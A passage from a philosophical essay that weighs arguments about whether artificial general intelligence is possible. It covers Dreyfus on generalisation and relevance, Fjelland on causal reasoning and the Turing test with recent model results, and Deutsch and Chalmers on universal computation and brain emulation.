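The brothers expected networks to have trouble with generalisation, which means giving the right output for inputs outside the training examples. A network should treat a new input like earlier ones of the same type, but it isn't obvious what "the same type" means. They mentioned intelligence-test questions that ask people to continue a sequence. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 2, 4 and 8, in positions 1, 2 and 3.

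| Position *n* | Rule A: 2ⁿ | Rule B: *n*² − *n* + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |

Both rules fit the examples perfectly, so the examples cannot settle which one is right, and the rules disagree about the fourth number. There are endless others. The formula

2ⁿ + *c*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

also fits all three examples, whatever number *c* is, because the added part is zero at positions 1, 2 and 3. At position 4 it equals 6*c*, so the answer is 16 + 6*c*, and by choosing *c* one can make the fourth number anything at all. More examples would eliminate some formulas but always leave infinitely many. Most people answer 16 because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. The brothers wanted to know where a network would get one.

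In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the events probably never happened, and *Detecting Tanks* quotes another article from 1992 that already calls the story a legend. In the story, researchers trained a network to distinguish photos of a forest with tanks from photos of the same forest without them. The network did well, even on photos it had not seen before, but failed on a new batch. The tank photos had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. The program that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the photos illustrates the same problem.

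Dreyfus conceded that shadows are as real as tanks, so the network in the story had made no mistake about the photos, but it had generalised in a way that nobody wanted. He thought that people see an object and its mirror image as similar partly because of the bodies they have. If a system treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with any red on it, people would call it stupid rather than credit it with a new insight.

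This objection is strongest where what is right depends on human agreement, as in choosing a suitable gift. It is weaker in chess or arithmetic, where a system that relies on strange resemblances may still get the right answer.

Researchers partly solved this problem by limiting in advance the patterns that a network could learn. If a designer allows only rules that multiply by a fixed number at each step, the first two numbers in the sequence are enough to single out doubling. The brothers replied that the intelligence in such a system belongs to the designer. The method works for toy problems, where the designer knows which generalisations are reasonable, but in ordinary life what is reasonable depends on the context. They suggested that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn to do so from its own experience,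 it would also need human desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could get hurt.

That conclusion goes well beyond the argument for it. The number sequence shows that a learner needs some bias toward certain patterns, because examples alone always fit more than one pattern, but not that the bias has to come from a human body or brain. For instance, a general preference for shorter formulas would favour doubling without tying the learner to one context.

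A network can also acquire human judgement from the examples people choose for it. Dreyfus acknowledged this in 1992, but thought it made the network's learning ability "almost illusory", because the trainer was supplying the intelligence. When the world changes abruptly, as in the 1973 oil crisis, even the trainer may not know the right answers. This is a good objection to calling such a network independent. But in making it, Dreyfus concedes that a network with no body can pick up people's judgements, at least while conditions stay the same.

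### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning offered a way to train a system without the trainer. The system tries actions, receives a signal of how good or bad each result is, and gradually favours the actions that lead to the best total reward. Dreyfus described a device learning the shortest route across a city. It stores an estimate of the remaining distance from each junction. If the estimate at one junction is 10 km, and the device takes a 2 km street to another junction where the estimate is 5 km, the route through that street comes to an estimated 7 km. The device therefore lowers its estimate for the first junction and becomes more likely to choose that street again. After enough trips, it can choose the best turn at every junction without ever having had a map.

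Dreyfus liked this approach because people also learn most of their skills by trial and error. He was impressed by a backgammon program that had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But in most real problems a learner keeps meeting situations it never met in training, so it has to generalise, which brings back the earlier difficulty.

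A machine also has to know which features of a situation matter. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager who sends in a substitute batter and wins. The team's owner complains that the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager answers that the substitute had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner points out that he did worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. They could go on indefinitely, because nothing in the statistics determines which ones to use. Finding out what is relevant requires knowing what sort of situation this is, which requires recalling the relevant past situations. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance.

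A program might escape the circle by recording how each feature affects the results. But some features matter only in combination, and thirty yes-or-no features have 2³⁰ (more than a billion) combinations. Dreyfus thought that the brain, with hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections, might gather enough statistics, but that no foreseeable computer could.

This part of his case depended on the hardware and methods of 1992. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned go entirely by playing against itself, without being given a list of the features that matter. Go has far too many positions for any program to visit, but AlphaGo Zero chose strong moves in positions it had never seen. So the difficulty of novel situations was not permanent, at least in a game with exact rules.

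Dreyfus's last worry was about how to define the reward. A program can be rewarded for a high score in a game or a short route, but no formula gives the satisfaction a person gets from each possible action in each possible situation. People don't need such a formula, because their needs and emotions directly give them a sense of what is appropriate. If those needs and emotions depend on having a vulnerable body and growing up in a culture, a programmer would have great trouble writing an equivalent reward.

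Dreyfus therefore saw a dilemma for all AI research. A symbolic system needs an explicit description of everything people understand by being human. A learning system doesn't need this description, but it has to be enough like people to generalise as they do. He thought building such a learning system was at least as unlikely to succeed as writing the description, and wrote that neural networks were perhaps just "getting [their] deserved chance to fail".

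### Robots and programs without a model of the world

Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to build machines that better fitted Heidegger's account of everyday activity. Several worked at MIT, where Dreyfus had met much hostility in the 1960s. In 2007 Dreyfus reviewed their work, which people had started to call Heideggerian AI, and asked whether any of it had overcome the frame problem.

Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that had no central map or plan. Conventional robots of the time built an internal description of the room, planned a route and then moved, and they had to update the description whenever anything changed. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors in layers. One layer made the robot turn away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third could steer the wandering toward distant places. If someone moved a chair, the robot sensed it in its new position and had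 no description to correct.

Dreyfus agreed with Brooks that the best way to find out about the world is usually to look at it. But Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features that their sensors could pick up, and they didn't learn. An obstacle had the same effect on them every time, whereas a person may walk around a chair, sit on it or stand on it to change a light bulb. Dreyfus thought Brooks had avoided the frame problem by leaving out significance altogether.

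Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, tried to reintroduce significance. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin fights bees by kicking blocks of ice at them. Pengi represented things by their role in what the penguin was doing, whereas a symbolic program would have given each bee a name and recorded its position. For example, "the bee that is chasing me" could refer to a different bee a moment later. Pengi also chose its actions directly from the situation, without searching through possible plans.

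Heidegger had described tools in a similar way. A carpenter absorbed in hammering is aware of driving in the nail, not of the hammer's weight and shape, and notices the weight if the hammer is too heavy. Dreyfus credited Agre and Chapman with turning this idea into a working program, which philosophers had not done. But he objected that they had decided beforehand what could be relevant in the game. Pengi could not learn a new distinction, so it never had to deal with a change in what was relevant.

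The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposed a more flexible version in 2005. His theory kept internal representations but made them brief and practical, such as "steer left here" rather than a description of a table. Wheeler also held that an agent sometimes responds to its surroundings without representing them. Dreyfus thought Wheeler was wrong to treat these cases as extremes, because they were the basic ones. A system with a stock of representations, however practical, still has to find the ones that matter at the moment, and Wheeler had not explained how it would.

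Dreyfus's main evidence for this last claim was that every attempt to solve the frame problem with representations had failed so far. Papert's objection to arguing from setbacks applies here too.

### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus preferred an alternative from Walter Freeman, a Berkeley neuroscientist who studied how rabbits recognise smells. When a hungry rabbit sniffs a carrot and eats it, the connections between brain cells that were active together become stronger. Later, even a faint whiff of carrot tips the whole smell-processing region into a characteristic pattern of activity. Freeman described such patterns as attractors, states that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a ball dropped anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. The pattern depends on what the smell has meant to the rabbit, and new experience reshapes the whole set of attractors. According to Freeman,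 this set collapses and forms again with every sniff.

If this is right, the rabbit's past successes and failures have already changed how its brain reacts, so the smell is significant from the start. The rabbit doesn't identify a chemical and then search its memory for facts about it. Dreyfus thought that human skill might work the same way. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but opens a window when the room gets too warm, and doesn't have to check whether writing on the blackboard has moved the windows. Other situations that have mattered before stay in the background, ready to attract attention. Dreyfus also returned to the goldenrod at the racetrack. He admitted that the ability to see its relevance had seemed almost magical, and said that with Freeman's help it no longer did.

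Freeman had also programmed his model on a digital computer. He argued that the brain jumps between distinct patterns, and that a computer can use numbers to represent those jumps even though the brain doesn't use numbers as symbols. Dreyfus accepted this and therefore thought that a program might reproduce the process that lets living things avoid the frame problem, though he added that only time would tell whether Freeman was on the right track.

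The evidence was limited, because Freeman had studied smell in rabbits and Dreyfus extended the idea to human attention mostly by analogy. Dreyfus also set aside the kinds of meaning that only people have and discussed the significance that people share with other animals. Even a perfect version of the model might therefore explain how a rabbit finds food but leave most of human intelligence unexplained.

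### Impossible, or only very difficult?

At the end of the 2007 review, Dreyfus argued that things matter to people in particular ways because of their needs, their size, how they move, and how they and their culture understand themselves. For a brain model to learn to act intelligently in the human world, he wrote, its programmers would also have to give it a detailed model of a body much like a human one, with similar pleasures, pains and cultural background. He dismissed the idea of supercomputers containing such models as a fantasy with no chance of coming true.

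Dreyfus's reason for this apparent claim of impossibility was the size of the task. He offered no argument that a computer could not run such a model, and he had already accepted a digital model of part of the brain. In 1992 he had written that people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware to produce intelligence in restricted domains, though he thought substantial progress very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He was pessimistic about what engineers would manage to build, but he never proved, or claimed to have proved, that no machine could be generally intelligent.

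The condition itself is more doubtful. Dreyfus may be right that a machine has to pick out roughly what people find significant to cope in their world, and that people find those things significant because of their bodies and upbringing. But it doesn't follow that a machine has to acquire the same sensitivity in the same way. A vet can learn what matters to a horse without having a horse's body or living as a horse does. Dreyfus could answer that vets also have bodies and know what pain and hunger are, so they already share a good deal with the horse. But then the condition depends on how much a learner has to share, and Dreyfus said only that it must be "enough".

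## Why does Ragnar Fjelland hold that AGI is impossible in principle?

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen in Norway, says that no machine could ever be generally intelligent, a claim Dreyfus stopped short of making. In 2020 Fjelland granted that AI had made tremendous progress since Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do*, but wrote that AGI "cannot in principle be realized" and that the project is a dead end. He shares Dreyfus's view of computers but supports it partly with a new argument about how anyone finds out what causes what.

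Fjelland doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Human-like intelligence includes knowing what causes what, and understanding other people and their situations.
2. Correlations alone don't reveal causes. To find causes, one must be able to intervene in the world.
3. To understand people, one must share their everyday world, which people do by growing up in it, belonging to a culture and acting there.
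4. Computers do none of these things, because they are not in the world.
5. So computers can neither handle causes nor understand people, and they will never acquire human-like intelligence as long as they do not "grow up, belong to a culture, and act in the world".

Few people would deny that general intelligence includes both abilities. The dispute is over whether a machine could have them without living as people do.

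### AlphaGo and the everyday world

Fjelland accepts early on that computers can handle tacit knowledge, which is a large concession given Dreyfus's argument from tacit knowledge. He bases it on the game of go, where expert players often can't say more about a position than that it has "good shape". DeepMind's AlphaGo trained on about 150,000 human games, then played against earlier versions of itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

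Fjelland denies that AlphaGo refutes Dreyfus, because he thinks its tacit knowledge is confined to an idealised "world of science". He takes the contrast between this world and the *lifeworld*, the world of ordinary experience, from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Galileo had said that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics, and physicists made great progress by attending only to what they could measure. Husserl thought that Galileo's successors mistook this simplified world for the real one. He held that even the most abstract science depends on the lifeworld. The evidence for relativity, for example, includes Albert Michelson's experiments with light, and to do such experiments physicists have to move around a laboratory, handle instruments, read scales and talk to each other.

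Go fits the idealised world well because its rules are exact and the whole board is visible. But Fjelland's concession also covers cats, which belong to the lifeworld. He says that people's knowledge of what a cat looks like is mostly tacit, that they learn it from examples, and that the same applies to neural networks. His answer is that people select the data, and that the data in the end consist of numbers. A photo in a computer does consist of numbers, but the eye also sends the brain a pattern of nerve signals that doesn't resemble a cat, so the form of the input can't be what keeps a machine out of the lifeworld.

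Fjelland borrows an example from the American writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled and hard-working psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients. Some are suicidal, some hallucinate, and some are terrified that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. The psychiatrist listens carefully and does everything possible, but they all get worse. Roszak then reveals that the office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and the patients are prisoners.

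Fjelland uses this example against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argued that if emotions are only biochemical algorithms, computers could decipher them better than any person. Fjelland seems right that no amount of biochemistry would explain these patients to someone who didn't know where they were. But Roszak supplies the missing context in a single sentence, and readers who know about the camps only from books understand at once. Fjelland replies that they understand only to some degree, and only because they are in the world too. That may be true, but it is a further claim. The example shows that anyone who lacks the context will misunderstand the patients, but it doesn't show how a person or a machine has to acquire that context.

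Fjelland also objects that if Harari is right, Harari's own statement is only the result of chemical algorithms, and asks how it could then be true. This isn't much of a difficulty, since a pocket calculator's answer that 7 × 8 is 56 is only the result of electrical processes and is still true.

### Correlation and cause

The causal half of the argument began as an attack on enthusiasm for Big Data. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, claimed that with enough data, correlations would make causal models unnecessary. A Google system that tracked influenza through people's searches seemed to support this. But in 2013 the system reported twice as many visits to doctors for flu-like illness as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. It had probably picked up searches that are common in winter whether or not people have flu.

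Fjelland points out that correlation is symmetric and causation isn't. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but if smoking causes cancer, cancer doesn't cause smoking. He describes a probabilistic cause C of an effect E by the condition

P(E | C) > P(E | not-C),

which means that E is more probable when C is present than when it is absent. He warns that this is less straightforward than it looks, and the algebra confirms it. The condition is equivalent to P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E), which stays the same if C and E change places. So whenever smokers are more likely than others to have lung cancer, people with lung cancer are more likely than others to be smokers, and the formula can't tell which is the cause.

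Fjelland says one can find the direction of causation by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. His historical example is John Snow, a London physician who investigated cholera around 1850. Households that bought water from a company with its intake at a polluted part of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000, compared with 37 for a rival company's customers and 59 in the rest of London. According to Fjelland, the epidemic ended after Snow sealed a pump he suspected.

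Closing the pump was an intervention, but Snow's comparison of the water companies wasn't, since he had no say in who bought water from whom. Researchers studying smoking checked whether it was more common among people with lung cancer than among people without it, because an experiment would have meant making one group smoke for decades. Fjelland describes this research himself and accepts that scientists sometimes have to find causes from correlations. Astronomers know that the moon causes tides, though nobody has ever moved the moon. Intervening is often the best way to find a cause, but even people don't always need to do it.

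### Pearl's three levels

Fjelland takes much of his case from *The Book of Why* (2018), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) sets out in the usual notation:

| Level | Question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is *y* among cases where we observe *x*? | P(*y* \| *x*) |
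| Intervention | How likely is *y* if we make *x* happen? | P(*y* \| do(*x*)) |
| Counterfactual | Given what did happen, how likely is it that *y* would have happened if *x* had been the case instead? | P(*y*ₓ \| *x*′, *y*′) |

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of whom took a new medicine.

| Illness | Took it | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
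| Mild | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 360 (72%) | 500 | 240 (48%) |

At the level of association the medicine looks excellent, because 72% of those who took it recovered and only 48% of the others did. But among mild cases it made no difference, and it made none among severe cases either. The doctors had mostly given it to patients who were likely to recover anyway. Severity is a *confounder*, something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If the hospital gave the medicine to all 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe, the recovery rate would be

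P(recovery | do(medicine)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6,

and it would also be 0.6 if nobody took it.

This calculation assumes that the doctors judged severity *before* treatment, which the table doesn't show. If they had handed out the medicine at random and recorded severity a week later, the same numbers would mean that the medicine had turned many severe illnesses into mild ones, and giving it to everyone would produce a recovery rate of 72% instead of 48%. The same 1,000 records therefore fit both a useless medicine and a very good one. *RAudit* (2026) summarises the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem: we cannot answer questions about interventions from data about associations alone, or counterfactual questions from data about interventions alone.

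The medicine also illustrates the last step. In a hypothetical randomised trial, 60% of patients recover with it and 60% recover without it. One patient took it and recovered. Would that patient have recovered anyway? If the medicine has no effect on anyone, the patient certainly would have. But the trial would have the same result if 40% of patients recover either way, 20% recover only with the medicine, 20% recover only without it, and 20% don't recover either way. In that case, the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway is two thirds (40 out of 60).

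Pearl and Mackenzie proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine has to answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old does. In 2018 they thought machine-learning programs still worked almost entirely at the level of association and lacked a causal model of reality. Fjelland agrees that the programs lack such a model but rejects giving them one as the solution. Nobody can have a model of reality, he says, because every model simplifies. In his view, the real problem is that computers have no bodies.

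But a three-year-old's grasp of the world is also greatly simplified, and it is enough to pass. In the hospital example, the only causal assumption needed was that severity came before treatment, and a date in the records could supply that. Pearl's mathematics implies that statistics without causal assumptions are not enough, but it doesn't specify where the assumptions come from or require whoever intervenes to have a body.

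### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A machine might still be unable to learn about causes if all it ever receives is a record of the past. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn from reading about experiments how to run successful ones of its own.

Their simulated world had five variables, A to E, connected by causal links that changed in every round. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see how the others changed, then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert, without acting during training. The researchers excluded from the recordings any case where D affected E, even indirectly. Then they let the network act in worlds where setting D was the main way to control E.

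The network did almost as well as possible. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of two simple rules of thumb or two methods based on correlation, so it had apparently learned to find a causal link of a kind it had never seen. In another test, a language model with 70 billion connections, trained only to predict text, had to work out which property of some objects (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. It saw four worked examples covering two of the properties and succeeded on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

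Lampinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the content of "passive" data. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental results even if the reader didn't do the experiment, and the internet is full of people describing what they tried and what happened. The team also stresses that the study was limited to tiny worlds and that learning by acting usually works better. The network still had to intervene in the new world to discover its links.

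That last finding supports Fjelland's view that interventions matter, but not the inference that intervening requires a body, because the network intervened by setting a number in a program. Fjelland could answer that five variables in a simulation are the sort of idealised world he has in mind. But software also intervenes in the everyday world. An online shop's program, which has no body, can run a controlled experiment on human behaviour by randomly showing visitors one of two versions of a page and measuring which version sells more.

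### How well do current models handle causes?

A machine could learn about causes, but it is unclear how well today's models do so. Sceptics suspect that language models are "causal parrots", repeating causal statements from their training text. *RAudit* notes that this is still in dispute. The suspicion looks justified for some small models. In *Caliper* (2026), researchers replaced the meaningful names in causal puzzles with anonymous ones, and five small models' scores on questions about interventions fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points. One model fell from 62% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

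Larger models do better, though less well on the higher levels. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,145 short texts and wrote a multiple-choice question about each one for each of the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A text about a heart patient, for instance, came with questions about what had caused the damage, what a certain operation would do, and whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had found the blockage earlier. They discarded cases where models could guess the causal link without reading the text. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 93% right on causes, 82% on interventions and 73% on counterfactuals. Even 73% is far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Stronger models have come out since.

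Answering questions about a text is easier than finding a cause. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a task much closer to what Fjelland says computers cannot do. Each model had to repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. It had only 15 experiments in which to change any of about 25 controls and see the results. The researchers gave the controls realistic names but assigned their causal roles at random, so the models could not rely on knowledge from their training text. They also included traps such as confounding. To pass, a model had to recommend a fix that recovered at least 90% of the possible benefit and give a largely correct account of the causes.

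GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. In some cases the correlation pointed in the opposite direction to the correct fix, so a model relying only on association would make matters worse. Astra still found the fix in 56% of its attempts at these cases, though they involved only six systems, with three attempts at each. When there were two independent causes, it succeeded in only 6% of cases. On a separate set of tasks, where the researchers told the models which causal question to answer, several models scored close to 100%.

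These systems are therefore unreliable at investigating problems, especially those with more than one cause. The scores don't show how a human engineer would have done, because the systems were compared with classical statistical procedures. But Fjelland claimed that computers *cannot* handle causality because they cannot intervene, and programs without bodies can now sometimes intervene and handle causality.

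### A failed conversation and a passed test

Fjelland supports the other half of his argument, about understanding, with conversations. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Fjelland tried the chatbot Mitsuku, a five-time winner of an annual contest based on the test. He asked Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb. When Fjelland asked why it was dumb, Mitsuku failed to follow the conversation and eventually replied, "Why do I exist?" Fjelland wrote that any child could have explained. He concluded that computers cannot pass the full test because they are not in the world and so have no understanding.

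Mitsuku followed rules written by people, so it was poor evidence about computers in general. Three weeks after the journal accepted Fjelland's article, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could converse far better.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report an experiment whose results they first released in March 2025. Judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games. In a later version of the experiment with 15-minute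 conversations, judges chose GPT-5 in 59% of its games.

This refutes Fjelland's prediction. If a machine has to be in the world to pass, then either GPT-4.5 is in the world, which Fjelland would surely deny, or the requirement is wrong. He also can no longer cite failed conversations as evidence that computers understand nothing.

GPT-4.5's result in the Turing test doesn't prove that it understands what it writes or that it is generally intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Benjamin Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Johnson reports that even Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who believe AGI has arrived, put the Turing test on the lowest of three tiers of evidence.

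Bergen also suggested that models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so without being told. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, got a different result in Finland. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for passing as a Finn, and added only a rule about the length of its answers. In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times, were wrong 16 times and were undecided three times. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, because spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish and there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in two of them.

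This result bears on the phrase "belong to a culture" because Segersven and Henttonen treat the test as a measure of credible membership in a social world. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to detect the model, and passing as a member in a typed chat requires much less than living as one. Another study that Segersven and Henttonen cite found that a language model knew the slang and facts of rock climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Still, a system that didn't grow up in a culture can evidently have some of the competence that people get by growing up in one.

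### How much does "as long as" leave open?

The words "as long as" make Fjelland's conclusion conditional, which fits badly with his claim that AGI is impossible in principle. To support that claim, he would have to show that no computer could ever meet the condition, but he offers no argument for this.

Suppose a household robot lives with a family for ten years, learning words from them, breaking things, being corrected, and remembering all of it. If that counts as growing up, AGI may be possible on Fjelland's own terms. He might reply that it doesn't count because the robot is only a machine, but then he is objecting to what the robot is made of, or to its not being alive, and his points about childhood and culture add nothing. He could also reply that the robot is in the world only to some degree. He accepts such degrees for people, who can partly understand a prisoner's life without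 having lived it, but he would then need to say what degree intelligence requires.

Copying raises another problem for Fjelland. Once one robot had grown up, its makers could copy its memory into a thousand others that had never had a childhood. If the copies were as intelligent as the original, intelligence would depend on the state that an upbringing produces, and there might be other ways to produce that state. If the copies were less intelligent, Fjelland would have to explain how machines that behave identically could differ in intelligence.

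### The restatement of 2024

Fjelland returned to the subject after ChatGPT appeared. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) discusses a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. He endorses their argument and says they show Dreyfus to have been basically right. ChatGPT and GPT-4 impress him, but he thinks they have the same weaknesses that Dreyfus identified fifty years earlier. He borrows the book's example of how long to pause in a conversation. The right length is different at a memorial dinner and in an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it changes if the other person glances at a phone, so a speaker has to understand the whole situation.

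His new argument is that a computer cannot in principle distinguish an object from a representation of it, or reality from appearance, because it is not in the world. He concludes that chatbots will always be unreliable. Reliability is a better target for criticism than performance on the Turing test, since language models do state falsehoods with confidence. But his claim that computers cannot make this distinction in principle is too strong. When a model runs a program it wrote and gets an error message, it has evidence that the program doesn't match the model's description of it, and it can use that evidence to correct the mistake. Models often check badly or not at all, which makes them less reliable but doesn't show that they are incapable of the distinction in principle.

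Fjelland disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will never rule the world. He thinks computers might do so in a loose sense without being intelligent, because people depend on them and lose skills they no longer practise. He calls this the degeneration effect. One of his examples is an airliner approaching Buffalo, whose autopilot switched itself off as the plane was losing lift. The captain took over and pulled the control back when he should have pushed it forward, and everyone on board died. In another, a cruise ship's satellite navigation failed soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the crew sailed on for about thirty hours without noticing that they were off course. The degeneration effect does not depend on AGI being impossible, and the danger could grow as machines improve, because people would have even less practice at taking over.

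## Why do Ben Goertzel and other optimists think AGI can be built?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, holds almost the opposite view to Fjelland's. He thinks the laws of physics guarantee that AGI is possible. Other optimists argue from what evolution has already done or from trends in computing. Goertzel has a theory of what a mind is and a design for building one.

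### The argument from universal computation

Deutsch's essay, in a shortened version on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), has a simple argument at its centre:

1. A general-purpose computer with the right program, and enough time and memory, can emulate any physical process in as much detail as anyone likes.
2. The brain is a physical object, and thinking is something it does.
3. So some program would make a computer think.

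The first premise is the *universality of computation*. A phone illustrates it in a limited way, since it can act as a calculator, a typewriter or a chess opponent without any change to its parts. Deutsch extends the idea from other machines to everything that obeys the laws of physics. He says this was only a guess until he proved it in the 1980s, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Searle noted that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraphs, and he suspected that the computer was just the latest metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality follows from known physics, so it isn't a metaphor.

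Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests a shorter argument. If a brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. This makes it plausible that *some* machine could be generally intelligent. But the machine might have to be made of something like brain tissue, so an optimist who thinks digital computers could be generally intelligent still needs universality or something like it.

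The argument's weak point is its assumption of "enough time and memory". Deutsch's proof concerns quantum computers, and an ordinary computer may need impractical amounts of both to do the same work. To simulate *n* interacting quantum particles directly, each with two possible states, it generally has to keep track of 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This would matter if thinking depended on delicate quantum effects, as Penrose believes. Deutsch and most of his colleagues doubt that it does. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't show what the program is or how to find it.

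The argument challenges Fjelland's claim that AGI is impossible in principle. If a computer can emulate any physical process, it can emulate a child growing up in a village, including the child's body and all the neighbours. Nobody will ever run such a program, but Fjelland would need to explain why the simulated child couldn't become intelligent.

### Copying a brain

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers offers an argument that is closer to engineering, because it suggests a way to get the program without understanding how thinking works:

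1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its inner processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behaviour. He adds the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to try.

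Someone who rejects the first premise has to say that something non-mechanical affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it interferes with neurons in ways nobody could emulate.

He also replies to Penrose that engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same non-algorithmic quantum process as the brain. Chalmers lists Dreyfus with Penrose as someone who thought no computational machine could ever emulate human thinking, but Dreyfus only doubted that anyone would manage it.

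That doubt applies to the second premise, which is the weakest. The main difficulty is measuring every connection in a brain and finding out how each one changes with experience. Storage is a smaller problem. If a brain has 200 trillion connections and the emulation keeps a four-byte number for each, it needs 800 terabytes, which a data centre can easily hold, though one number per connection may be far too few. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose book Fjelland endorsed, go further and deny that any mathematical model of a brain could be accurate enough.

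Chalmers also accepts that copying brains more accurately doesn't make the copies more intelligent. A perfect copy of an average person would be only as intelligent as that person, though it might run faster.

### Would a simulated brain really think?

A critic in Dreyfus's tradition can object that simulating a process isn't the same as carrying it out, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Dreyfus made the related point that planets move according to differential equations without solving them.

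The example of the planets is a good objection to the theory that the brain works by computing, but the emulation argument doesn't depend on that theory. A computer can simulate the solar system even though the solar system isn't a computer, and the same could be true of a brain.

The storm comparison is harder to judge, because some simulations do produce the real thing. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. A simulated heart doesn't pump blood, because pumping means moving a physical liquid. The brain is more like the calculator, since it controls behaviour mostly by sending signals along nerves. If an emulation sent the same signals at the same moments, a robot arm connected to it would pick up a real cup. So the objection doesn't show that an accurate emulation would be less *capable* than a person.

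This objection is stronger against the claim that the emulation would understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers thinks it would, because he holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain has the same kind of mind. Searle disagreed. Chalmers's main argument avoids this question by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He reasons that machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

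Critics can still say that signals to an arm are useless without an arm, so an emulated brain would need a body or a good simulation of one. Most optimists could accept that for a copied brain, since the original evolved to control a body, but it doesn't follow that every kind of AGI would need a body.

### What evolution managed

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

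The doubtful step is the inference that because evolution produced intelligence, we can too. Evolution may have needed an enormously complicated history or extraordinary luck, and its success on Earth is weak evidence about the odds. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in a billion planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would look back on a complete series of successful steps, and nobody on the other planets would be there to notice the failures.

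This objection concerns only how hard AGI would be to build. Evolution produced intelligence from unintelligent matter without a designer. But it did so in animals that had bodies and had to survive, so a follower of Dreyfus can accept the argument and still expect engineers to need the same conditions.

### Extrapolating from faster computers

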